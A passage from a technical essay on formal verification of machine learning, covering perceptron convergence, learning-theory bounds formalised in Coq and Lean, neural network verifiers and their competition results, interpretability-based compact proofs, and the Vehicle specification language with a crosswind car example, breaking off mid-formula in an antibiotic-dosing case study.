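There is a proof that training finishes for one very simple learner, the *perceptron*, which Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957. It multiplies an input x by a list of weights w and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of w · x. During training it goes through examples with known labels l, replaces w with w + l·x whenever it gets one wrong, and stops after a full pass without mistakes.

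Murphy, Gray and Stewart (2017), in *Verified Perceptron Convergence Theorem*, proved in Coq that this process stops whenever the examples are *linearly separable*, meaning that some weights w\* classify them all correctly. The argument counts the corrections. Suppose that w starts at 0, that w\* has length 1, that l(w\* · x) is at least a for every example, and that no x is longer than R. Each correction raises w\* · w by at least a, so after k corrections w has a length of at least ak. But each correction also raises the squared length of w by at most R², because w had put that example on the wrong side. Together,

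a²k² ≤ ‖w‖² ≤ R²k, and therefore k ≤ R²/a².

With R = 10 and a = 1, the perceptron makes at most 100 corrections. If no weights can separate the data, it runs forever. Murphy and colleagues had not yet written a verified test for separability.

Murphy and colleagues tried their program on 208 sonar readings from rocks and metal cylinders, which took 275,227 passes to separate. The verified program, which uses exact fractions, took 2.14 hours, while an unverified C++ program with exact fractions took 6.56 hours. A C++ version with floating-point numbers took 49 seconds, but because of rounding errors its final weights misclassified two of the readings. They also built a verified checker that tests weights from any source against the training data. The check took 0.3 seconds here, so a fast untrusted trainer can supply the weights as a certificate, much as an untrusted planner can supply estimated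 values.

The convergence proof does not extend to networks with several layers and curved activation functions, for which training may fail to converge. AI systems are now making it much easier to check more advanced convergence theorems. *ProofLoom* (2026) describes a fully automated system that translates a published optimisation algorithm and its convergence proof into Lean, filling in missing theory as needed. *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) presents a new result that researchers translated into Lean using GPT-6 Astra. The result concerns *convex* losses, which are shaped like a bowl, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum. The losses of deep networks are generally not convex.

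### From training data to new data

A perceptron that classifies every training example correctly may still do badly on new ones. Statistical learning theory bounds the difference. Bagnall and Stewart, in *Certifying the True Error*, proved such a bound in Coq and applied it to real networks. Let H be the set of all possible parameter settings, and let the m training examples be independent draws from a distribution D. Then

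Pr[ true accuracy + ε < training accuracy ] ≤ |H| · e^(−2ε²m).

The true accuracy is the average over D, and the probability is over the choice of training examples. For a network fixed in advance, the probability that its accuracy on a random sample exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2ε²m). But training uses the sample to select a network, so the bound multiplies this probability by the number of networks that training could have selected.

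Bagnall and Stewart used a network with one hidden layer of 10 units, trained on 240,000 images of handwritten digits. With each weight rounded to 2 bits, the parameters take up 15,944 bits, so |H| is 2¹⁵⁹⁴⁴. Setting the right-hand side to one in a billion gives ε = 0.152. The network's training accuracy was 92.5%, which guarantees a true accuracy of about 77%.

| Weights | Parameters | Training accuracy | Guaranteed from training data | Guaranteed from 40,000 test images |
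|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 15,944 bits | 92.5% | 77% | 91% |
| 16-bit | 127,104 bits | 95.8% | 53% | 94% |

The 16-bit network is more accurate but has a weaker guarantee from its training data, because there are far more possible 16-bit networks. A guarantee from separate test images doesn't include the factor |H|, because the network is fixed before anyone looks at those images.

This theorem holds regardless of how training works. Bagnall and Stewart trained their networks in TensorFlow, and the bound would hold even if TensorFlow had bugs. But they relied on unverified scripts to measure the accuracy that goes into the formula.

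The bound scales badly with model size. By the same formula, a model with a billion 16-bit parameters would need over 500 billion independent examples to bring ε down to 0.1. More refined bounds exist, but according to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), those for deep models are typically vacuous, impossible to compute or limited to particular kinds of model.

### Learning theory in Lean

Counting networks is impossible when the parameters are real numbers. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, verified a bound that replaces the count with a measure of flexibility. The *Rademacher complexity* R of a class of functions is high if, for almost any random sequence of plus and minus signs, some function in the class matches the signs well. If losses lie between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss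 on n training examples differs from the true average by at most

2R + b · √(2 log(1/δ) / n)

for every function in the class at once. Sonoda and colleagues worked out R for linear predictors with limited weights. The project took more than two years, and they wrote most of the proofs by hand.

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, produced about 30,000 lines of Lean in roughly 500 hours of supervised work with Claude Code. Their library contains sharper tools, which they applied to linear regression. The AI handled the detailed steps well, but it missed three false statements in several rounds of its own checks. As its attempts to prove them kept failing, it proposed increasingly drastic restructuring, until people found counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues now recommend that a person review each statement before anyone tries to prove it.

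Formalisation also brings out assumptions that textbooks skip. A standard proof considers the event that at least one function in a class looks much better on the training sample than on a second sample. If the class is uncountable, this event may not be measurable in the usual sense, so assigning it a probability needs justification. *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning* (Gupta, 2026) shows that a weaker condition is enough for this proof, and its main results are checked in Lean. The gap does not affect networks stored in a computer, which have only finitely many possible parameter settings.

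*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) combines learning theory with tools that verify individual networks. For one particular data set, these tools prove a form of *stability*, which roughly means that a small change to the training data has little effect on the result. A new statistical inequality then extends the guarantee to other data sets from the same distribution.

### Rare and adversarial inputs

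The guarantees in this field have roughly the form

Pr over S ~ Dⁿ [ Pr over x ~ D ( h_S is wrong on x ) ≤ α ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where S is the training set, h_S the network that results from it, and α the permitted error rate. Both the training examples and the new input x come from the same distribution D. A safety property has to hold for every x, whereas this formula lets the network be wrong on any set of inputs whose total probability under D is at most α.

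Suppose a child is on the road in one of every 10,000 images a car's camera records. A classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 94% could miss the child every time. To show that the overall error rate is below one in 10,000, with the same one-in-a-billion chance of being misled, the classifier would have to classify about 200,000 independent test images without a mistake. It might still fail in every situation that occurs once in a million images.

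An attacker does not draw inputs from D. *Robustness* requires that small changes to an input cause only small changes in the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that this requirement covers inputs that are in no data set, and conclude that a network cannot learn it from data alone. Bagnall and Stewart warn that their guarantee does not cover poisoned training data or a distribution that shifts after deployment. For an agent, some shift is almost inevitable, because its actions affect what it observes next. Recordings of careful drivers contain few skids, but a car trained on them will skid more often if it takes corners faster than those drivers did.

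### A correct trainer with the wrong objective

Even without rare events, attackers or shifts, a correct trainer can produce an unsafe network. The earlier network, v = w · x + b, sets a vehicle's speed from the distance x to the next vehicle, on roads where the speed limit is 5. Suppose the objective is to match the speeds of recorded human drivers, who all drove at 0.08x. A correct trainer finds w = 0.08 and b = 0. Its gradients are unbiased, its loss is convex, and the network predicts new recordings from the same drivers perfectly. But on an open road, where x = 100, the network sets a speed of 8, which is over the limit.

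A bug could even have prevented the violation here, since a trainer that stopped too early, at w = 0.04, would have produced a network that never exceeds 4. Better data or a different objective might also have prevented it, but theorems about the training code take both as given.

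## Proving properties of learned parameters

Once training ends and the parameters are fixed, one can try to prove properties of those particular values. A proof about `control` can follow the programmer's reasons for each test. The 5, for example, is there because somebody set a speed limit. Nobody chose the parameters of a trained network for a reason, so most proofs about trained networks consist of calculation. Networks that start from different random values can also reach similar accuracy with very different parameters, as Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A theorem about one such network does not carry over to the next, and further training can make it false.

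### The verification problem

Let f be a trained network that turns a list of m numbers into a list of n numbers. Let P be a condition on the inputs and Q a condition on the outputs. The verification problem is to decide whether

> for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

A program called a *verifier* tries either to find a *counterexample*, an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or to prove that none exists. If it does neither within the time limit, we still don't know whether the property holds.

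The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to an intruding aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible messages, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the system issues the message with the lowest score. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one of the rules the software's engineers wrote: if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Here P is a list of five intervals, one for each measurement, and Q is the condition that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

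P covers infinitely many inputs, so a verifier cannot try them all. It can use *bound propagation*, which computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every output the network can give on those inputs. Many networks apply the function ReLU between layers, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit that applies it is a *neuron*. Take a tiny network with two neurons,

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

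and let x lie between −1 and 1. Each neuron gives a number between 0 and 1, so bound propagation puts y between 0 and 2. In fact y is the absolute value of x, and its true range is 0 to 1. The computed range is too wide because the calculation treats the neurons as independent, although x cannot be positive and negative at once.

A range that is too wide is still safe to use, since it leaves out no possible output. But it may fail to settle the question. To prove that y ≤ 1.5, the verifier can split the problem on the sign of x:

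- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) is between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is between 0 and 1.
- If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is between 0 and 1, so y is again between 0 and 1.

The bound holds in both cases, which completes the proof.

The best tools keep track of straight lines as well as ranges. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

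y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1,

which is exact and needs no split. Lines do not always work so well. The expression ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(x) is always 0, but the best lines show only that it is at most 1. To prove that it never exceeds 0.5, the verifier has to split after all.

### Up to 2ⁿ cases

A neuron is *undecided* if the bounds allow its input to have either sign. n undecided neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. Each combination is easy to check because a ReLU neuron passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs 0 for a negative one, so fixing every sign makes the whole network a linear function. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there can be far too many combinations to check one by one. Verifiers therefore use *branch and bound*. They split the problem by the sign of one undecided neuron's input, recompute the bounds in both branches, drop any branch where the bounds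 prove Q, and continue with the rest.

This can save a lot of work, but probably not in every case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is *NP-complete*, even when P and Q are simple linear conditions. This means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. All known methods for NP-complete problems can take exponential time.

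One can see the hardness by turning logical formulas into networks. Suppose a formula consists of many clauses like "a or b or not c", and somebody wants to know whether all of them can be true together. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

gives 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. A first output equal to 1 minus the sum of these neurons reaches 1 only when every clause is true. Two more neurons per variable can compute ½ − |x − ½|, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If a second output adds these up, requiring it to be at most 0 excludes fractional inputs. An input that meets both conditions is a solution to the formula. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore solve all such formulas quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

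### What the tools can do

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, has compared verifiers on standard problems since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track had 9. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 regular-track problems, either by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

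The next edition was larger. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

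α,β-CROWN combines line-based bounds, whose slopes it adjusts to make them tighter, with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The organisers also ran a deliberately simple tool that uses similar lines but never splits. It produced 544 proofs, so most of the winner's proofs needed more than good bounds.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
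| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | rules linking situations to advice | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | one class for a whole box of inputs | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same class after tiny pixel changes | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | same class after tiny pixel changes | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
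| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | same class after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

Verifying ACAS Xu properties originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 problems, and α,β-CROWN often needs only about two seconds. In 47 of the problems, the tools found a situation in which the network breaks the rule. The competition also includes 100 networks that encode logical formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled all of them. NP-completeness limits what a verifier can do in the worst case, but many useful problems are much easier.

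The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet the winner settled all of the VGG16 problems. If P permits only very small changes to an image, most neurons keep the same sign, leaving few undecided. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. To make verification feasible, the benchmark's designers gave the transformers only two or three layers, and these networks classify about 60% of images correctly.

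The percentages also depend on how the organisers chose the problems. For the vision transformers, the designers removed images that a standard attack could break and images that a basic method could verify, so the winner's 61.5% applies only to the harder cases that remained. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 remaining properties, but almost none of these are false, so this benchmark would hardly penalise a tool that reported a proof every time. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

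Even α,β-CROWN got one answer wrong, and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A verifier's answer without a certificate is therefore weaker evidence than a proof that a small kernel has checked. Because of rounding, Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

*Certified training* makes networks easier to verify by penalising loose bounds during training. Ladner and colleagues report results for several such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network classifies 83.5% of the test images correctly. Its proved accuracy is 66.0%, which is the share of images for which α,β-CROWN proved that the answer is correct and stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. The verifier timed out on another 6.6%,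 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps has an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a proved accuracy of only 35.5%. A wider version of the first network has a slightly higher ordinary accuracy of 85.4% but a lower proved accuracy of 60.3%, and the verifier timed out on more than twice as many images.

### The distance to language models

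Large language models now reach about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers.

The closest attempt on a real language model uses GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to show that GPT-2's predicted next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the text. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method succeeded on 20 of 50 samples. The guarantee is partly empirical because it depends on multiplying an error estimate by a safety factor of 2, which the researchers checked by testing. They found no false guarantees at that setting.

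Even a complete proof of this kind would cover only one token after one piece of text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible texts of eight tokens. A language model also adds each token it produces to its input and runs again, so a proof about a whole answer would have to cover every sequence of tokens the model could produce.

### Compact proofs

Verifiers like α,β-CROWN treat the parameters as arbitrary numbers. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network has learned, and a proof that used that algorithm might be much shorter. Gross and colleagues tested this idea on 151 very small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. A transformer's *attention* step combines information from different positions in a sequence, giving some positions more weight than others.

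The 151 models started from different random parameters, and each learned to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models answer 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs correctly. The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on this accuracy across all possible inputs, not just those close to a particular input.

Each of their proofs has two parts. One is a program C that takes a model's parameters and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that

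C(M) ≤ the true accuracy of M

for every model M with this design, however well or badly it works. Running C on the parameters of one model then gives a guarantee for that model. The argument is short and people can follow its reasons, while the calculation deals with the numbers that nobody chose. For a large model the calculation takes up nearly all of the proof, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in C.

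The simplest C runs the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, and with eight numbers instead of four it would take at least 16.8 million times as many.

The researchers first worked out how the models operate so that they could shorten the proof. The attention step puts more weight on larger numbers, almost regardless of their position, and the rest of the network mostly copies whatever receives attention. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 60, 59, 59, 59, the 60 therefore gets about 53% of the attention and the three 59s share the rest.

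The first shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average. If no single smaller number can make the output differ from the maximum, then no mixture of smaller numbers can. So the proof only needs to check inputs with at most three different values: the maximum, the last number in the sequence, and one other. This cuts the work to about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy.

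A proof that goes further no longer checks every combination of three values. It bounds different parts of the network separately and assumes the worst case for each, even if those worst cases cannot happen together. The guaranteed accuracy falls to 34.9%. Bounding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) separately doubled the upper bound on y for the same reason.

The researchers recovered much of the loss with a simple trick. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can examine only two variables at a time. Minimising f and g separately lets y take one value in f and another in g. If g depends mostly on y, one can add its average over z to f before minimising. This leaves only a small remainder to minimise separately, so the mismatch in y matters much less. The trick raises the guarantee to 70.2%.

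| How C works | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Checks inputs with at most three different values | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Bounds parts separately, with the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Bounds parts separately, without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also uses a crude approximation of one part | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. They also relied on more understanding, which the researchers measured by counting the free parameters an explanation leaves open, with fewer meaning more understanding. The count is about 2³⁰ for the exhaustive proof and between 2¹² and 2¹⁴ for the others.

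How tight a bound a proof gives also depends on how well the explanation behind it fits the model. The strongest pattern in a model's attention parameters is that larger numbers get more attention, and on average this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. Some models fit this description better than others, and proofs of the same kind tended to give tighter bounds for the better-fitting models. For one type of proof, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds. A proof can therefore test an interpretation, because a wrong or incomplete explanation gives a weak guarantee.

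### Errors that add up

Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle is what they call compounding structureless noise. No explanation fits a network perfectly, and a proof has to assume that the unexplained part does the greatest possible damage. In these models, the attention pattern comes from multiplying several tables of parameters. Approximating the finished product by its strongest pattern leaves a small error, but approximating each table first and combining the worst cases gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which makes the guarantee useless. The actual errors largely cancel, but the researchers know of no short argument that they must.

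A network with many layers makes this worse. If e is the error bound after one layer, the bound after the next is

K · e + (new error),

where K limits how much that layer can magnify a difference in its input. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.01 per layer, the bound after 12 layers is about 41.

Later projects extended the approach to other tasks. In 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues applied it to networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Another team studied networks that learn *group operations*, a family that includes modular addition and the shuffling of objects. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that this team showed a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without a longer proof.

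All of this work required people to write a new argument for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a way to automate this step. A *crosscoder* is a tool that learns to describe a network's activity in many layers at once as a combination of *features*, which ideally correspond to concepts that people recognise. A general recipe can use the layer-by-layer formula above to turn any crosscoder into a bound on the loss of the network it describes.

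The researchers tried this mainly on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The bound for the whole model was too loose to guarantee anything, although bounds within some single layers were informative. Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Penalising such overlaps while training the crosscoder raised the average share of the strongest feature at each neuron from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. The researchers say the procedure is not yet practical for large models.

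On this evidence, interpretability can greatly shorten proofs but is a long way from supplying them for large models. The four-million-fold reduction came from understanding the network, but that network had one layer and a task that takes one sentence to describe. Even there, the next step in compression weakened the proven bound by 25 percentage points. AI systems may soon take over the work of finding explanations and writing arguments, as they are doing with verifiers. That would not remove the compounding errors, which arise because nobody has a short explanation of why the leftovers cancel. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens, which could produce useful numbers for large models, though these would no longer be guarantees.

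Like the guarantees from learning theory, a bound on accuracy allows rare failures. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows failures on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the models fail on only about 13,000.

### What there is to prove

Faster verifiers and shorter proofs help only if someone can write down P and Q. This is straightforward for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical measurements and its outputs are five fixed messages. An engineer can state the rule about an intruder directly ahead without knowing anything about neural networks.

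A network that detects pedestrians receives a list of pixel values. The rule should be "if the image shows a pedestrian, the network reports one", but nobody has a formula for deciding which lists of pixel values show a pedestrian, and with such a formula there would be little need for the network.

Researchers usually prove *local robustness* instead. For a given image x₀, it requires that

> for every x, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ,

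where ‖·‖ measures the distance between two lists of numbers, and ε and δ are small. For a classifier, the second condition is usually that the class stays the same. This replaces the missing definition with one photograph that a person has already labelled. The theorem covers slightly altered versions of that photograph. A picture of the same pedestrian one step to the left usually differs by far more than ε in many pixels, so the theorem does not cover it. Robustness is also compatible with being wrong: a network that never reports a pedestrian is perfectly robust.

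Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the set of images a camera will actually record usually has no precise definition, so proving robustness in small regions around every training image covers only an approximation of that set. Training sets can also contain hundreds of millions of examples, too many to write into a specification. A designer cannot require robustness everywhere either, because the answer has to change somewhere between an image with a pedestrian and one without.

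Another approach is to let a second network supply the definition. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generator draws road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a verifier checks that another network estimates the distance correctly. P then consists of intervals for the distance and for four numbers that vary the surroundings. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems. But the proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, so it does not apply to a vehicle lying on its side if the generator never learned to draw one.

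The same difficulty arises with the competition's sentence classifiers. One sorts questions put to a medical chatbot, and the other recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For each sentence of the kind to be recognised, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer for every point in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

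Neither result applies directly to sentences. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the lists, which is far larger than the classifier's roughly 4,000 parameters.

Recognising a type of question is still much easier than recognising a harmful answer, because whether an answer is harmful depends on facts outside the text. The same dose of a medicine can be correct for an adult and fatal for a child, and a recipe can be harmless until someone combines it with another. If a designer trained a classifier to detect harmful answers and proved that a chatbot never produces anything it rejects, the theorem would show that two trained networks agree, and any errors in how the classifier identifies harm would carry over to the guarantee.

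## Carrying a network's proof into a proof assistant

When a verifier such as α,β-CROWN settles a problem, it prints a verdict, which a proof assistant cannot use because its kernel accepts only proofs. If an agent combines ordinary code with a trained network, the designer needs some way to attach the verified property to the network's type, so that proofs about the rest of the program can use it.

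### Robustness as a refinement type

The most direct way is to write the network into the program as an ordinary value and give it a refinement type. Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2020), in *Neural networks, secure by construction*, built two libraries that do this: StarChild for F\* and Lazuli for Liquid Haskell, a version of the language Haskell with refinement types. For the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), such a type could be

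```
{ f : Network | for every x, if -1 ≤ x ≤ 1 then f(x) ≤ 1.5 }
```

For a classifier, the condition could be robustness. The compiler turns the condition and the network's parameters into a formula and passes it to a general-purpose solver like Z3. The user doesn't have to convert the network to another format or learn how the solver works. If retraining produces parameters that violate the condition, the program no longer compiles, so this is correct-by-construction programming in the strict sense.

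The first experiments suggested that the approach could make verification much less work for the user, but they also showed that these solvers do not scale to the sizes that neural networks require. General solvers lack the bounds that specialised verifiers use to discard most combinations of signs. Proof assistants also scale poorly. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues report in *Vehicle* that the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons, or a few thousand weights.

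### The case for a single language

Cordeiro and colleagues nevertheless argue that the ideal solution is one dependently typed language for the whole process, from training to proof. Developers now train a network in one system, export it to a file format called ONNX, and write the property to be proved in a separate language, VNN-LIB. ONNX doesn't formally define its operations, and its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image recognition, in a single sentence without mathematics. VNN-LIB also lacks a formal definition, and can refer to only one network at a time. A robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

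Types in a single language could express facts about the training process, the input data, the network and the arithmetic, so a programmer could not treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. Training would become a search for a program of a given type.

Cordeiro and colleagues concede several difficulties. The types would include every conversion between physical quantities and a network's inputs, but somebody would still have to prove properties of those conversions. Fast numerical libraries could not be used until somebody verified them or generated equivalent code from a specification. Existing tools have been in development for much longer, and checking such elaborate types efficiently is still hard. For the near term, they recommend a common specification language whose compiler passes each task to an existing tool, ideally one that returns a certificate.

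### A car in the wind

Vehicle is a specification language of this kind. It relies on a decomposition of the safety proof. Let N be the network, S the ordinary software around it, W the model of the world, and Φ the safety property of the whole system. The designer looks for a property ψ of the network such that

> ψ(N) holds, and for every function f, ψ(f) implies Φ(W(S(f))).

A neural network verifier proves the first half. A person or an AI system proves the second half in a proof assistant without looking at the network's parameters. After retraining, only the first half needs a new proof.

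The standard example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind. At each step the wind speed changes by at most 1, and a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25. A network receives the current reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The property ψ is

> if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, then |controller(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

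The theorem is that a car with such a controller never leaves the road. To see why, let p, q and r be three successive positions. If neither the controller nor the wind changed anything, the car would repeat its last sideways movement, q − p. The controller adds its output c, and the wind adds a change d, so

r = q + (q − p) + c + d.

The two sensor readings are p + e₁ and q + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the errors. According to ψ, c = −2(q + e₂) + (p + e₁) + m for some m between −1.25 and 1.25. Substituting this makes both positions cancel:

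r = e₁ − 2e₂ + m + d.

The size of r is therefore less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3, so the car is still on the road. The argument uses ψ, which applies only if both readings are within 3.25, and they are because p and q are within 3 and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. If the car starts at rest on the centre line in still air, its first step takes it at most 1 metre to the side, and the argument covers every later step by induction.

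The four limits use up the road's width exactly. With a sensor error of 0.3, the same sum would be 3.15 and the proof would fail.

The induction covers a drive of any length. Most automatic tools for systems with neural controllers instead calculate, step by step, which states the system can reach, and they rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. But the example is so simple that one line of code could replace the network, since the formula −2x₀ + x₁ satisfies ψ with m = 0. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy scenario and point out that a real controller would have other tasks, such as reaching a destination and avoiding obstacles. The range allowed for m leaves a network some freedom to perform them.

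### The embedding gap

The property ψ is about metres, but networks usually train better on inputs scaled to a standard range. Here, the program converts each reading x to z = (x + 4)/8, which maps the range from −4 to 4 onto the range from 0 to 1. Vehicle therefore translates ψ into two questions about scaled numbers. One asks the verifier Marabou to find values with

> 0.09375 ≤ z₀ ≤ 0.90625, 0.09375 ≤ z₁ ≤ 0.90625 and 16z₀ − 8z₁ + y ≥ 5.25,

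where y is the network's output. The other replaces the last condition with 16z₀ − 8z₁ + y ≤ 2.75. If neither has a solution, ψ is true. The number 0.90625 is just 3.25 metres after scaling, and 5.25 comes from the limit of 1.25, but few readers would recognise the road in these formulas.

The difference between the two statements is called the *embedding gap*. Network verifiers are not designed to reason about arbitrary conversion code, or about inputs that can take only a few separate values. A proof assistant can reason about both, but a person would have to write out the scaled property, which for an image may involve tens of thousands of inputs. Designers have usually written the specification three times, for training, verification and the system proof, and trusted that the versions agree. With Vehicle, the designer writes ψ and the conversion once, in metres, and the compiler uses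 algebra to eliminate the physical variables.

The compiler also turns ψ into a training loss that measures how far the network is from satisfying ψ. With one common translation, an output that brings the quantity in ψ to 1.5 would incur a loss of 0.25. Training on this loss does not guarantee that the network satisfies ψ, so Marabou still has to check the trained network.

Some conversions lose information the verifier needs. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that the program encodes as 0 or 1. Restricting the verifier to these two values adds a case split for each such input, so developers usually allow everything from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to no real input. The method also needs a ψ to start with, so Daggitt and colleagues say it does not easily apply to images and language.

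### An assumption tied to a file

After Marabou has confirmed ψ, Vehicle writes a file for the proof assistant. In Agda, this file declares the network as a postulate, with no definition. It then states ψ and, in place of a proof, calls Vehicle to check that verification succeeded. Vehicle looks up the stored result and compares a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the network's file, with the hash it recorded during verification. If somebody has retrained the network, the hashes differ and the Agda proof fails. Agda users recheck their proofs several times a minute, and the stored result lets them do so without rerunning Marabou.

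So the result enters the proof assistant as an assumption. The hash shows that the file has not changed since Marabou examined it, but not that Marabou was right. The trusted base includes Marabou and the Vehicle compiler, whose training and verification parts contain about 60,000 lines of Haskell. The developers have proved in Agda that the translations for training and for the verifier are sound, but they have not proved that the translation into Agda is.

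In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues extended Vehicle to three more proof assistants and proved the theorem about the car in all four.

| Proof assistant | Dependent types | How the verifier's result enters | Compares the file's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | yes | a postulated network, with a call to Vehicle in place of a proof | yes |
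| Rocq | yes | an axiom about a function whose contents are hidden | yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | no | an assumption that applies only inside a marked block of theory | no |
| Imandra | no | an axiom about a function whose contents are hidden | no |

Each new translation took fewer than 1,000 lines of code in Vehicle. Isabelle's version perhaps shows most clearly what has been proved, because every theorem in the block visibly depends on the assumption, whereas an axiom applies everywhere.

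The 2026 paper also defends keeping the network outside the proof assistant. Earlier projects that represented trained networks inside Rocq, Isabelle or Imandra supported only three kinds of operation, while the machine learning library PyTorch has about 3,500. Training inside a proof assistant would mean rebuilding PyTorch for each one. The drawback of keeping the network outside is that no proof can refer to its internal structure. The researchers know of no practical case that requires such a proof, although proofs based on mechanistic interpretability, such as those by Gross and colleagues on small transformers, would need to refer to that structure.

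### A device that doses an antibiotic

The wind example moves in discrete steps. In the 2026 paper's second case study, a device gives a patient doses of the antibiotic vancomycin at regular intervals, while the drug's concentration changes continuously. A network chooses each dose from the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe.

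After a single dose D, the standard model gives a concentration at time t of

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V · (kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

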